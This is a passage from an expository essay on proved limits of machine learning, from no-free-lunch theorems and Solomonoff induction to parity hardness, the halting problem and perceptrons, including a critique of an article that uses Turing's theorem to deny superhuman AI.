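Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David's 2014 textbook on machine learning contains a version of the no-free-lunch theorem that makes no assumption about how likely each task is. For any learner and any number of examples $m$ less than half the number of possible inputs, there is a task, with one correct label for each input, on which the learner's error exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. Hirata's *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof.

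The proof labels $2m$ equally likely inputs by coin flips, much as in the lower bound based on the VC dimension. The $m$ examples cover at most half of the inputs, and the learner gets half of the rest wrong on average, so its average error is at least 1/4. At least one labelling therefore gives an expected error of at least 1/4, and the proof uses that labelling as the task. If the error on this task exceeds 1/8 with probability $p$, the expected error is at most $p + (1-p)/8$, so $p$ must be at least 1/7.

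If each input consists of thirty yes-or-no measurements, there are about 1.07 billion possible inputs. Every learner fails on some task with these inputs, even if it receives 500 million examples.

Under Wolpert's theorem, all learners have the same error on unseen inputs when averaged over all possible tasks. The textbook theorem concerns the worst case, counts errors on both seen and unseen inputs, and allows some learners to be better than others. For each learner, there is a task on which it fails but another learner makes no errors, though that other learner may simply ignore the data and always output the correct labelling for that task. Sterkenburg and Grünwald conclude that no procedure working from data alone can succeed on every task where some procedure succeeds. Every learner needs an inductive bias, a built-in preference for some rules over others that fit the data equally well.

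Neither theorem shows that a learner's bias is wrong for the tasks people care about, because the task the learner fails on may never come up. This matters for the arguments against human-level AI examined in a later section.

### Real data and simple rules

Nearly all possible ways of labelling a dataset have no pattern, just as nearly all long strings of coin flips have no description much shorter than themselves. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2024) uses this fact to prove a no free lunch theorem. A classifier that predicts labels well can also be used to compress them, because we can write down the classifier and then use very few bits for each label to which it gives a high probability. Random labels can almost never be compressed, so no short classifier can predict them well.

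In their theorem, a dataset has $n$ labels drawn uniformly from $C$ classes. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every classifier $p$ has an average loss, in bits per label, of at least

$$\log_2 C - \frac{K(p) + 2\log_2 K(p) + \log_2(1/\delta) + c}{n},$$

where $K(p)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the classifier and $c$ is a constant. With a million yes-or-no labels, a classifier that takes 100,000 bits to describe has a loss of at least about 0.9 bits per label, while blind guessing has a loss of 1. Unlike Wolpert's theorem, this one includes the training examples. A classifier can fit random labels only if it is big enough to store them.

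Real datasets compress better than uniformly random data would. Goldblum and colleagues used bzip2, an ordinary compression program, to reduce a collection of Amazon reviews to 393 megabytes. When they shuffled the data first, it shrank only to 837 megabytes. Recorded speech shrank to 8.36 gigabytes, or 9.69 after shuffling. The chance that uniformly drawn text would compress as well as the reviews did is less than 1 in $10^{1{,}292{,}913{,}987}$. Since the theorem is about labels, they also used trained networks to compress the labels of image collections and of tables of data from various fields, and most of the label sets shrank well below the size of a plain list.

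Structure in the data helps only a learner whose bias favors it. Three experiments looked for such a bias in neural networks:

- The researchers arranged tables of data, such as records of airline delays, as the pixels of an image and gave them to a small network designed for pictures. Neighboring pixels had nothing to do with each other, yet the network predicted well. A bound based only on how far the trained network could be compressed accounted for most of its accuracy.
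- They generated number sequences from short formulas. The formula $(2+i) \times i$, for example, gives 0, 3, 8, 15. The probability that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, assigned to a sequence fell exponentially with the length of the shortest formula for it. The largest version gave simple sequences more probability than the smallest did.
- They had GPT-2 models with random, untrained parameters produce a million strings of ten bits. Strings that repeat a short unit, such as 0101010101, came up far more often than others. Such a network can therefore continue simple strings better than chance, although its average over all 1,024 strings is exactly 50%.

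The third experiment is the most informative about where the bias comes from. GPT-3 could have learned a bias toward simple sequences from human text, but an untrained network could not have. This experiment is also the narrowest, since repetition in ten-bit strings is only one form of simplicity.

Goldblum and colleagues also dispute the common inference from the no free lunch theorems that people must design a special learner for each problem. They calculate that 20,000 validation examples are enough to choose among 100 million models while keeping the gap between validation and test error below 3.4 percentage points. A single program could therefore choose the model for each problem.

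Later studies tested the same idea on other models. In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used Chinchilla, a model trained mainly on text, to compress pieces of photographs to 43.4% of their raw size and speech to 16.4%, better than the standard formats PNG and FLAC. These results show that the model's predictions carry over to pictures and sound. They do not bound the Kolmogorov complexity of either, because the figures leave out the size of the model, which is far larger than the data it compressed. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard and colleagues (2025) varied the random starting parameters of networks to weaken their preference for simple rules. The networks then did worse on structured tasks, which is stronger evidence than a correlation that the preference causes their success.

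A learner may be unable to find a pattern even if the pattern has a short description. For example, an encryption pad generated from a 128-bit key has a very short description, but nobody knows a practical way to predict its next bit.

### Solomonoff induction

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a predictor that takes the preference for simplicity to its extreme. It sees a sequence of bits one at a time and predicts the next one. In a simplified version, every program that prints an endless sequence has a weight of $2^{-k}$, where $k$ is the program's length in bits. No program in the programming language is the beginning of another, which keeps the total weight at or below 1. After each bit, the predictor discards every program that printed a different one. It then predicts whichever bit the remaining programs with more total weight print next.

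Suppose a 1,000-bit program generates the sequence. The predictor never discards that program, so the total weight never falls below $2^{-1000}$. The total starts at no more than 1, and each wrong prediction removes at least half of the remaining weight. The predictor can therefore make at most 1,000 mistakes, so from some point on every prediction is right. The sequence can be the binary digits of π or the output of any other program.

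A similar argument covers sequences that involve chance. Let $\mu_i$ be the $i$-th computable probability distribution, with weight $w_i$, and let $\xi$ be the weighted mixture of all of them. The mixture gives any data $x$ a probability of at least $w_i\,\mu_i(x)$. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) uses this to show that the mixture's total loss exceeds that of $\mu_i$ by at most $-\log_2 w_i$ bits, however long the sequence gets.

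All of this is consistent with the no free lunch theorems. An endless series of fair coin flips has probability zero of matching any program's output, so the uniform distribution gives no weight to exactly the sequences on which Solomonoff's method succeeds. Lattimore and Hutter, in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011), prove a related result for labelling tasks: with well-chosen training data, a learner that prefers simple labellings does well on every task whose labelling is simple compared with the number of inputs. They show that a random choice of training data is good enough. Wolpert objects that attempts of this kind just assume a particular distribution over tasks. He is right that they assume something, but the assumption that some program generates the data is much weaker than those most working learners depend on.

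No computer can carry out Solomonoff's method. To count the votes, it would have to determine which programs will print more output and which never will, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide this in general. The philosopher Hilary Putnam published a more direct argument in 1963. It is a diagonal argument, which takes a procedure and builds a case that contradicts it at every step. Here the procedure is a program that predicts the next bit of a sequence, and the case is a sequence in which each bit is the opposite of the program's guess. (If the program predicts with probabilities, each bit is one to which it gives a probability of one half or less.) Another program can generate this sequence by running the predictor, so the sequence is computable, but the predictor never learns it. So no computable predictor succeeds on every computable sequence.

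A computer can approximate Solomonoff's probabilities, but it cannot calculate how close its approximations are. Sterkenburg points out that anyone who uses the approximations has to decide when to stop computing and make a prediction. If a program makes that decision, the whole procedure is computable, and Putnam's argument applies to it. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) likewise concludes that no computable approximation has the same long-run behavior as the original.

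The choice of programming language is another difficulty. A program that is short in one language may be long in another, and for any given sequence, the right choice of language can make the difference in probability arbitrarily large. Sterkenburg also doubts that the method supports Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple explanations. The proof of success relies on every computable hypothesis having some weight above zero, and many other weightings would satisfy that. This is a fair point about the proof, but any weighting over infinitely many programs must give nearly all the long ones a tiny share.

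### How complex a predictor has to be

*Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) shows that no short program can learn even all the reasonably simple sequences, given unlimited time, memory and data. A predictor learns a sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes on it.

Legg's Lemma 3.3 starts from a sequence in which each bit is the opposite of the predictor's guess. Others have since applied this construction to language models. Legg adds a measure of the sequence's complexity. A program that generates the sequence needs only the predictor's code and a fixed number of extra bits, $c$, to run it and reverse its guesses, so this sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor that fails on it.

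To prove Theorem 4.3, suppose a predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to $n$. If its own complexity were below $n - c$, some sequence it cannot learn would have complexity below $n$, which contradicts the assumption. Its complexity is therefore at least $n - c$.

This bound is almost exact. Lemma 4.2 describes a predictor of complexity about $n + 2\log_2 n$ that learns all these sequences. The predictor has built into it the number of programs of at most $n$ bits that print endless sequences. To predict the next bit, it runs all programs of at most $n$ bits in parallel until that many of them have printed enough bits, then follows one that matches the data. Once the sequence is long enough, only the endless programs can have printed that many bits, so the predictor can use the built-in number to separate them from the programs that stop printing.

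The theorem applies only to a predictor that must learn *all* the sequences up to a given complexity. A predictor can still learn individual sequences more complex than itself. One that always guesses 0, for example, learns every sequence that ends in zeros, including one that begins with a trillion random bits. Legg also proves that one short, fixed program learns every sequence whose $n$-th bit takes fewer than $2^n$ steps to compute, once $n$ is large. So if a sequence requires a more complex predictor, every program that generates it must take at least $2^n$ steps to reach the $n$-th bit for infinitely many $n$, although the sequence can begin with an easy stretch of any length. The short program is impractical because it needs up to about $4^{n+1}$ steps to make a prediction from $n$ bits.

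The complexity of a predictor includes everything built into it before it sees the sequence. A trained network with a billion 16-bit parameters can have a complexity of up to 16 billion bits, so the theorem does not rule out powerful predictors that get their complexity from training data. It does give reason to doubt that a short master algorithm could succeed without such data.

Legg's Theorem 7.1 limits what mathematicians can prove about predictors that learn all sequences up to a given complexity. For any consistent formal system, there is some $m$ such that the system cannot prove that any particular predictor learns all sequences up to a complexity $n$ greater than $m$. Otherwise a short program could search through all proofs, find such a predictor and print it, which is impossible because every such predictor is too complex for a short program to print. A predictor can still work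 without a proof that it does. Legg estimates $m$ at around 1,000 bits and expects that work on very general predictors will have to become mainly experimental.

Some predictors can also be better than others without any being best. Sterkenburg and Grünwald report results by the philosopher Gordon Belot showing that for every predictor, there is another that succeeds in all the same cases and some further ones. One way to build the second predictor is to have it predict a sequence that defeats the first, then switch to the first predictor's guesses as soon as the data differ from that sequence.

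### Gold's theorem on learning a language

Legg's idea of eventual success goes back to a 1967 paper on grammar by E. Mark Gold, *Language Identification in the Limit*. Gold treated a language as a set of strings, such as all the grammatical sentences of English. The learner has a list of candidate languages. An opponent secretly picks one and presents its strings one by one, in any order, as long as every string turns up eventually. After each string the learner names a candidate, and it identifies the language if all its guesses are correct from some point on. The learner never sees a string from outside the language, and nobody tells it whether a guess was right.

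Gold proved that no learner can do this for every language in certain simple classes. One such class is the regular languages, those that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can recognize. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) gives a proof that uses sets of integers as languages, simplified here. The candidate languages are the set of all integers and the sets of integers from 0 up, from −1 up, from −2 up, and so on. The opponent shows 0, 1, 2 and so on until the learner guesses "from 0 up". If the learner never does, the opponent shows that whole language and the learner fails on it. Once the learner guesses it, the opponent shows −1 and continues upward until the guess is "from −1 up", then shows −2, and so on. A learner that gets through every stage never settles on a guess, and the opponent eventually shows every integer, so the learner fails on "all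 integers".

In 1980 Dana Angluin characterized the classes of languages that can be identified. Each language in the class must have a finite set of telltale strings, and no smaller candidate within that language can contain them all. "All integers" has no telltales, because any finite set of integers also fits a smaller candidate, such as "from −100 up" or one that starts lower.

Linguists and psychologists applied Gold's theorem to how children learn language. In 1970 the psychologists Roger Brown and Camille Hanlon found that parents' approval depended much more on whether what a child said was true than on whether it was grammatical. Many linguists and psychologists reasoned that if children learn almost entirely from correct sentences, and Gold had proved that correct sentences are not enough, children must be born with knowledge that narrows down the possible grammars. In its bluntest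 form, the claim was that nobody can learn a language from text alone.

Gold was more cautious, suggesting that the class of possible human languages might be much smaller than the standard classes of grammars, that children might receive corrections in a form researchers had not recognized, or that the order of the examples might be restricted. His theorem applies to learners that must learn *every* language in a large class exactly, even when an opponent controls the order of the examples. The no free lunch theorems already imply that a child or a machine needs some inductive bias, but Gold's theorem doesn't show that this bias has to be knowledge of grammar.

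### Sentences that arrive at random

The opponent is powerful because he can withhold an informative string for as long as he likes. Two of the candidate languages in Kleinberg and Mullainathan's paper are all strings and all strings of even length. The opponent can show a million even strings when the true language is all strings. But if the examples are drawn at random, and half the strings drawn from the larger language are odd, the probability of that language producing 20 even strings in a row is less than one in a million, so the absence of odd strings is evidence for the smaller language.

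James Horning proved in 1969 that a learner can learn a large class of grammars from correct sentences if each grammar comes with probabilities and the sentences are drawn at random from it. Angluin showed in 1988 that random examples make far more classes identifiable if the probabilities come from a list the learner can compute, but no more than Gold's opponent allows if the probabilities can be anything. In 2007 Nick Chater and Paul Vitányi used Solomonoff's method to prove that an ideal learner can come to predict a language from correct sentences alone, provided that some computable process generates them. Their learner is uncomputable, so the result shows that the text contains the information, but not that a child or a machine can extract it.

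### Generating without identifying

Kleinberg and Mullainathan kept Gold's opponent but asked the learner to produce new strings from the language instead of naming it. They proved that one algorithm can do this for every countable list of infinite languages. After some finite number of examples, every string it produces is new and valid. The algorithm only needs to be able to check whether a given string belongs to a given language on the list.

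This is easy for the sets of integers, because a learner that has seen 7 can output 8, which belongs to every candidate set that contains 7. The learner doesn't have to identify where the set begins.

Generating valid new strings is harder in general, because the surviving candidates may have no new string in common. A learner that generates from the first candidate on the list until an example rules it out, and then moves on to the next, can get stuck on a candidate that is too large. If a language that contains the true one plus other strings comes earlier on the list, every example fits it, so the learner never drops it and may produce invalid strings for ever.

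Kleinberg and Mullainathan solve this by preferring smaller languages. They call a candidate critical if it fits all the examples so far and lies inside every earlier candidate that also fits them. At step $t$, the algorithm generates from the last critical candidate among the first $t$. Examples eventually rule out every earlier candidate that does not contain the true language, and from then on the true language is critical. Any critical candidate further down the list must lie inside the true language, so its strings are valid too, although the algorithm never finds out which candidate is the true one.

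The result removes one reason for thinking fluent machines are impossible, since the learner can generate valid output even when an adversary chooses the examples. It does not explain how well actual language models perform. The theorem gives no general limit on how many examples the learner needs, and *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) notes that the number can depend on both the language and the order of the examples. The algorithm also has no limit on computation and remembers every example. *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory* (2026) studies learners that cannot remember them all.

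The algorithm may also end up generating from a smaller and smaller part of the language. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) shows that, for a large class of generators, covering the whole language without producing invalid strings is impossible wherever identification in Gold's sense is impossible. In the example with integers, a learner must know where the set begins to produce every valid number and no others. But Kleinberg and Fan Wei proved in 2025 that a generator can always cover a positive fraction of the target language, measured along a fixed ordering of the strings.

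## Tasks where the data suffice but the computation does not

Most of the limits discussed so far would hold even for a learner with unlimited computing power. Learning also has computational limits, like the one that seems to protect a message encrypted with a stretched key.

### A hidden subset of 100 bits

Suppose someone secretly chooses a subset of the positions from 1 to 100. Each example is a string of 100 random bits, labeled 1 if the chosen positions contain an odd number of ones and 0 if an even number. This kind of rule is called a parity. There are $2^{100}$ possible subsets and each label carries at most one bit of information, so the learner needs at least 100 examples to identify the subset.

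An example with three positions shows how to find the subset. Suppose the examples are 110 with label 1, 011 with label 1, and 111 with label 0. We can add two strings position by position, with 1 + 1 = 0, and add their labels the same way to get the correct label for the new string. The first and third examples add up to 001 with label 1, so position 3 is in the subset. Adding 001 to the second example gives 010 with label 0, so position 2 is not in the subset. Adding 010 to the first example gives 100 with label 1, so position 1 is in the subset.

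Gaussian elimination, the school method for simultaneous equations, can find the subset of bits whose parity determines each label. If each example has 100 bits, 110 random examples determine the subset with a probability above 99.9%. According to *Computationally Efficient Replicable Learning of Parities and Applications* (2026), the number of steps grows as $md^2$ for $m$ examples of $d$ bits, which is about a million here. Trying every subset would take about $10^{30}$ attempts.

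### Learners that see only averages

Many learners use their data only through averages. In the basic form of neural network training, for example, each parameter moves in the direction that reduces the average error over the examples. Michael Kearns's statistical query model describes such learners. The learner receives answers to queries rather than individual examples. Each query is about how often a random labelled example has some property, such as "position 7 is 1 and the label is 1", and the answer is correct to within a tolerance $\tau$. With real data, averaging over roughly $1/\tau^2$ examples gives this accuracy.

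A learner can find out almost nothing about a parity from averages. Suppose it asks how often the label is 1 when positions 3 and 7 both contain ones. If the subset includes any other position, the answer is exactly one half, because the bit in that position is equally likely to make the total odd or even. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all strings, so for any query, at most $1/\tau^2$ subsets would give an answer more than $\tau$ away from the answer for coin-flip labels. With a tolerance $\tau$ of 0.001, a query may rule out no more than a million of the $10^{30}$ subsets.

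Reyzin (2020), in *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms*, gives the general bound. Let $d$ be the largest number of rules in the class that are nearly uncorrelated with one another. The learner then needs at least

$$\frac{d\tau^2 - 1}{2}$$

queries to do even slightly better than guessing. For parities on 100 bits, $d$ is $2^{100}$, so a learner with a tolerance of 0.001 needs about $6 \times 10^{23}$ queries. The VC dimension of the same class is only 100, which is why so few examples contain the answer. The bound depends on no unproved assumption, but it applies only to learners that work through averages, and Gaussian elimination does not.

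*Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) applies this result to neural networks. A network whose width is proportional to the number of inputs can represent every parity, so no polynomial number of steps is enough for gradient descent, the standard training method, to learn every rule such a network can represent. The result covers training that averages over the whole dataset at each step, but not the usual variant that uses small random batches. It is also a worst-case result, so gradient descent may still learn most other rules efficiently.

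Here too, the general bound rules out an algorithm that learns every parity, but it doesn't rule out one that learns a particular parity. A program that always outputs the parity of all 100 bits "learns" that parity without any data. Shoshani and Shamir (2025) point out in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* that the bound therefore doesn't explain why networks fail on one fixed parity. They close part of this gap by proving that a network with one hidden layer, trained by a slightly randomized form of gradient descent, learns nothing meaningful about any fixed parity above a certain size.

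### Adding noise

Kearns proved that any class of rules a learner can learn efficiently from averages is also efficiently learnable when chance flips some of the labels, because the learner can correct the averages for the noise. Gaussian elimination has no such protection. It adds many examples together, and an odd number of flipped labels makes the sum wrong. If each label is wrong with probability $\eta$, Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*, calculate that the sum of $s$ labels is right with probability

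$$\frac12 + \frac12(1-2\eta)^s.$$

With 10% noise, a sum of 50 labels is right 50.0007% of the time.

The data still contain the answer. Given 400 examples with 10% noise, the true subset matches about 360 of the labels, and the chance that any other subset matches even 340 is less than one in $10^{16}$. But the true subset is hard to find. One method is to pick 100 examples, assume that all their labels are right, solve the equations and test the solution on the remaining examples. About one pick in 38,000 has no wrong labels, so an ordinary computer can solve the problem with 100 bits. With 1,000 bits, the same method would need more than $10^{45}$ picks.

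Blum and colleagues found a method whose running time grows more slowly. It collects so many examples that many of them agree on a block of positions, then adds pairs that agree, which turns the block to zeros. After a few rounds, it has strings with a single 1, each the sum of relatively few examples, so their labels are right noticeably more than half the time. For $n$ positions, the time and the number of examples are both about $2^{cn/\log n}$ for some constant $c$. This still grows faster than any fixed power of $n$, but *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) lists it as the best known result. The method also uses far more data than the problem requires in principle. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2025) studies whether efficient learners must sometimes use this extra data.

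Noisy parity is therefore only believed to be hard, whereas the bound on statistical queries is a theorem. Different data can also remove the difficulty. Suppose each example includes a running total: the parity of the chosen positions among the first one, the first two, and so on. At each step the learner only has to find out whether the new bit changes the total, which it can do by averaging over the examples, even with some noise. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) uses noisy parity as a case where intermediate steps make learning tractable, although learning from the final labels alone is believed to be hard. For transformers, the type of network behind most language models, *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) proves a much better learning bound for parity with a chain of thought, the intermediate text that a model writes and reads back before it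 answers.

### Ciphers as learning problems

In 1989 Kearns and Leslie Valiant showed that if a public-key cipher is secure, no efficient learner can learn its decryption rule. In such a cipher, anyone can encrypt a message, but only the holder of a secret key can decrypt it quickly. An eavesdropper can therefore encrypt random bits herself and collect as many pairs of ciphertext and message as she likes. These pairs are labelled examples of the decryption rule. If an efficient learner could turn them into a rule that predicts the message bit for new ciphertexts, she would have broken the cipher.

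The examples do contain the answer. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, show that if $\ell$ bits are enough to describe any rule in a class, then

$$m \geq \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ell \ln 2 + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

examples are enough. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every rule in the class that fits all of them has an error of at most $\varepsilon$. For a cipher with a 2,048-bit key, about 142,000 examples give an error below 1% with 99% probability. A learner with unlimited time could try every key and keep one that fits.

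Goldberg and colleagues also prove a version for pseudorandom functions, which have a secret key and outputs that no efficient test can distinguish from coin flips. Suppose an efficient learner could predict such a function slightly better than chance. Someone could then test an unknown source by giving the learner some examples from it and checking its prediction on a new one. The prediction would be right more than half the time if the source were the pseudorandom function, but only half the time if the outputs were coin flips. This would be an efficient test that distinguishes the two, so no such learner can exist. The proof uses a random key and random inputs, so the hardness isn't confined to a few rules.

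These results assume that the cipher is secure, which nobody has proved, for reasons a later section explains. Whether the assumption holds also depends on the type of computer. Kearns and Valiant relied on the difficulty of problems such as factoring large numbers, which a sufficiently large quantum computer could solve efficiently.

The theorems rule out an efficient learner that works for *every* rule a small circuit can compute, because ciphers are among those rules. Goldberg and colleagues see no conflict with the success of machine learning, because nobody has shown that the methods used in practice are guaranteed to learn every such rule. People can't work out a good cipher's key from examples either, so the argument doesn't show that people have an advantage over machines.

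### The smallest program that fits the data

The learners in the previous section that preferred short programs had unlimited time to find them. In 1991 Ker-I Ko asked how hard the search is when the programs must also run quickly. The problem is to decide, given labelled examples, a size limit and a time limit, whether some program within both limits gets every label right. Checking a proposed program is easy, so the question was whether finding one is NP-hard. Ko showed that NP-hardness could not be proved with a large family of standard techniques.

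Hirahara (2022), in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, proved that it is. In the theorem, an algorithm receives a size $s$ and a description of a source of labelled $n$-bit strings, and has to distinguish two cases:

- Some fast program of size $s$ labels every string correctly.
- Every program of size up to $s \cdot n^{\varepsilon}$ is right barely more than half the time, even with unlimited running time.

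Here $\varepsilon$ shrinks very slowly as $n$ grows, so the gap between the two sizes keeps widening, but more slowly than any fixed power of $n$. As with other NP-hardness results, the task's intractability depends on an assumption, in this case that some problems in NP have no efficient randomized algorithm.

The short program in the first case computes a parity. Hirahara notes that Gaussian elimination easily finds *some* rule that fits, but it is hard to tell whether a rule with a short description fits. The subset "every third position" has a short description however many positions there are, but most subsets do not. If the examples leave many subsets possible, elimination returns one of them regardless of whether it has a short description.

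A learner may not need the shortest rule. Any parity on $n$ positions takes at most $n$ bits to write down, so by the formula above, any parity that fits a number of examples proportional to $n$ will predict well. Finding the short program helps mainly when there are fewer examples than that. Hirahara calls it an outstanding open question whether, for ordinary circuits, finding *any* efficient rule that predicts well is NP-hard.

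### Hard in the worst case, easy in many others

In the early 1970s Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin independently proved that satisfiability, the general form of 3-SAT, is among the hardest problems in NP. In 3-SAT, every condition in the formula joins three statements with "or". The version with two statements per condition, called 2-SAT, is easy to solve.

Suppose a host wants to satisfy three conditions: Ann or Bob comes, Ann stays away or Cara comes, and Ann stays away or Cara stays away. If Ann comes, the second condition forces Cara to come and the third forces her to stay away. So Ann must stay away, and the first condition then forces Bob to come. In 2-SAT, each condition has two parts, and if one fails, the other must hold, so each assumption leads to a single chain of consequences. If the chain ends without a contradiction, the solver can keep the assumption permanently. With 1,000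 guests, this takes at most 2,000 chains. In 3-SAT, a condition whose first part fails still leaves a choice between the other two, and the number of combinations can multiply with each such choice.

NP-hardness concerns only the worst case. For any single formula, either the program "print yes" or the program "print no" gives the right answer immediately. Even if P differs from NP, every problem in NP might have an efficient algorithm that is right on almost all inputs. Complexity theorists call this hypothetical world Heuristica, and Goldberg and colleagues note that nobody knows whether we live in it.

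In *A Sharp Characterization of Pessiland*, Hirahara and Nanashima prove that NP is hard on average if and only if it is hard on average to approximate the size of the smallest program that fits data well, in a setting where the labels need not follow any exact rule. Hirahara's 2022 theorem does not establish average-case hardness. Anyone who uses it to argue that a practical task is infeasible, as in the claimed reduction to human behavior that a later section examines, has to show that the instances of that task are hard.

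### Questions that no program can answer in general

Some limits remain even if a program may run for any finite time. The best known concerns the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Turing's proof is another diagonal argument. Suppose a tester program always gives the right answer. Someone could then write a program D that reads the text of any program P and uses the tester to check whether P stops when given its own text as input. If the answer is yes, D runs forever, and if the answer is no, D stops. When D is run on its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what the tester predicts. The tester is wrong about D, so no such tester exists.

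The theorem rules out a procedure that always answers and is right about *every* program, but a tester can still be right about a particular program, or about a very large class of them. A program without loops or other repetition always stops. A tester can find out whether a program stops within a million steps by running it for that many steps. A program with a fixed amount of memory and no outside input must either stop or return to an earlier state and repeat forever, so a tester can in principle determine which. A tester can also avoid ever being wrong if it is allowed to answer "don't know".

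In 1951 Henry Rice generalized Turing's result by showing that no procedure can decide for every program whether its behavior has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. For example, a perfect test for whether a program prints the number 3 would solve the halting problem. Given any program P, someone can write a new program that runs P with its output hidden and then prints 3. The new program prints 3 exactly when P stops, so testing it would show whether P stops. Individual cases can still be obvious, and Salvo's *Cannot Compute* gives the example of a program whose first line is an instruction to print 3.

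Rice's theorem applies to questions about what programs compute, not to questions about their text, such as its length. Brcic and Yampolskiy report a related result that no program can decide, for every learning algorithm and dataset, whether the algorithm will always underfit, meaning that it misses patterns in the data however long it trains.

Brcic and Yampolskiy also conclude that impossibility results of this type rule out 100% guarantees of security. That is too broad if it refers to individual systems. Rice's theorem rules out a checker that works for all programs, but engineers can write a program together with a proof that it behaves as intended, as the developers of the seL4 operating-system kernel did. A trained neural network of fixed size computes each output in a fixed number of steps and has finitely many possible inputs, so a checker could in principle test them all. There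 are too many to test in practice, so the limit is computational.

### A learning problem that the axioms do not settle

Shai Ben-David and four colleagues found a different kind of limit in *Learnability can be undecidable* (2019). Their learner receives random numbers between 0 and 1 from an unknown distribution that uses only finitely many of them. At least two-thirds of the time, it must output a finite set that contains at least two-thirds of the probability. The number of examples is fixed in advance, however many numbers the distribution uses, so outputting only the examples it received isn't enough.

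The same problem is easy for whole numbers from 0 up. The learner outputs every whole number up to the largest one it has seen, and three examples are enough. This doesn't work for numbers between 0 and 1, because infinitely many of them are below any example except 0. The continuum hypothesis is that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of real numbers. If it is true, there is a way to order the numbers between 0 and 1 so that the predecessors of each number can be matched with whole numbers. The learner takes the example that comes last in this order, matches its predecessors with whole numbers, and uses the earlier method on the remaining examples.

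If the set of real numbers is large enough, however, no learner succeeds. The standard axioms of set theory, if consistent, allow both possibilities, so they can neither prove nor disprove that the problem is learnable. "Undecidable" here means that the axioms don't settle a single question. The halting problem is undecidable in a different sense, because no program correctly answers every question in an infinite family.

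The result also rules out any single number that determines learnability for all problems of this general type, as the VC dimension does for yes-or-no rules. The theorem has no direct consequence for actual computers. Its learner can be any mathematical function, including one that no program can compute. A computer that stores each number in 64 bits can represent only finitely many numbers, so it can output all of them and succeed without any examples.

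### A misreading of the halting problem

In September 2026 the Ukrainian news site InternetUA published *Межа суперінтелекту*, an article on the supposed limit of superintelligence. It traces its argument to an article on the science site Futura whose link includes the words "why AI will never surpass us". The argument is that artificial general intelligence would still be a computing system, so the halting problem would apply to it and some problems would always be beyond it. InternetUA concludes that an all-powerful digital mind is impossible and that this refutes the idea of a technological singularity.

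Turing's result does rule out an all-powerful AI, if "all-powerful" means able to solve every problem. But a superhuman system only has to do better than people, and the theorem doesn't compare machines with people. To conclude from it that AI will never surpass us, someone would have to show that people can decide whether any given program stops, and nobody can decide this. For example, around 1637 Pierre de Fermat claimed that no positive whole numbers satisfy $x^n + y^n = z^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. A short program can search for a counterexample and stop if it finds one, but mathematicians only proved in 1994 that this program runs forever.

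The argument about the singularity has the same gap. According to InternetUA, futurists such as Ray Kurzweil believe that self-improving machines will eventually solve every problem. Turing's theorem does refute that view, but it does not limit how fast machines can improve or how far they can surpass people. A system that settled every halting question people have settled, and at least one they have not, would be superhuman at the task in Turing's theorem without contradicting it.

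## Limits proved for perceptrons and transformers

Some impossibility proofs apply to only one design of machine, unlike Turing's theorem on the halting problem, which applies to every program. The best-known example concerns the perceptron, a simple learning machine that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed in the late 1950s.

### What a perceptron cannot compute

A perceptron gives a yes-or-no answer about a picture made of black and white squares. It runs a fixed set of small tests on the picture, and each test the picture passes adds its weight, which may be negative, to a total. If the total exceeds a threshold, the answer is yes. Training changes the weights and the threshold but not the tests. *Perceptrons* (Minsky and Papert, 1969) gives the example of a seesaw with seven evenly spaced places for pebbles. If the weights run from −3 on the far left to +3 on the far right, the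 seesaw tips right exactly when the total is above 0.

A perceptron with unrestricted tests could compute anything, because a single test could compute the whole answer. Minsky and Papert therefore studied machines in which each test depends on a limited number of squares, or on squares within a small region. Such machines can still do some things that look difficult, such as detecting whether a figure is convex. A figure is convex if every straight line between two of its points stays inside it, so tests on three points at a time (two points and one between them) are enough.

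Parity is much harder for perceptrons. A simple case has two squares and tests that each depend on one square, with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ for black squares and a threshold $\theta$. To compute parity, the perceptron must output yes when exactly one square is black.

- With no black squares, the total is 0, so $\theta$ must be at least 0.
- With one black square, the total is $w_1$ or $w_2$, so both must exceed $\theta$.
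- With two black squares, the total is $w_1 + w_2$, which is more than $2\theta$ and therefore more than $\theta$. The machine says yes, which is wrong.

For $n$ squares, at least one test must depend on all $n$ of them. Suppose every test depends on at most $k$ squares. Rearranging the squares doesn't change the parity, so the average of the total over all rearrangements still separates odd from even. This average is a polynomial of degree at most $k$ in $m$, the number of black squares. As $m$ goes from 0 to $n$, the polynomial has to cross the threshold $n$ times, but a polynomial of degree at most $k$ can cross it at most $k$ times. So $k$ is at least $n$.

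The other famous result is that a perceptron whose tests each cover only a limited width can't always detect whether a figure is connected, meaning all in one piece. One example is a figure with three long parallel bars, where a short link at each end joins the middle bar to either the top or the bottom one. If both links go to the top bar, the bottom bar is separate. Moving either link down connects the figure, so either move must raise the perceptron's total above the threshold. If the bars are too long for any test to cover both ends, the two increases add up, so moving both links raises the total even further. The perceptron then classifies the figure as connected, even though the top bar is now separate.

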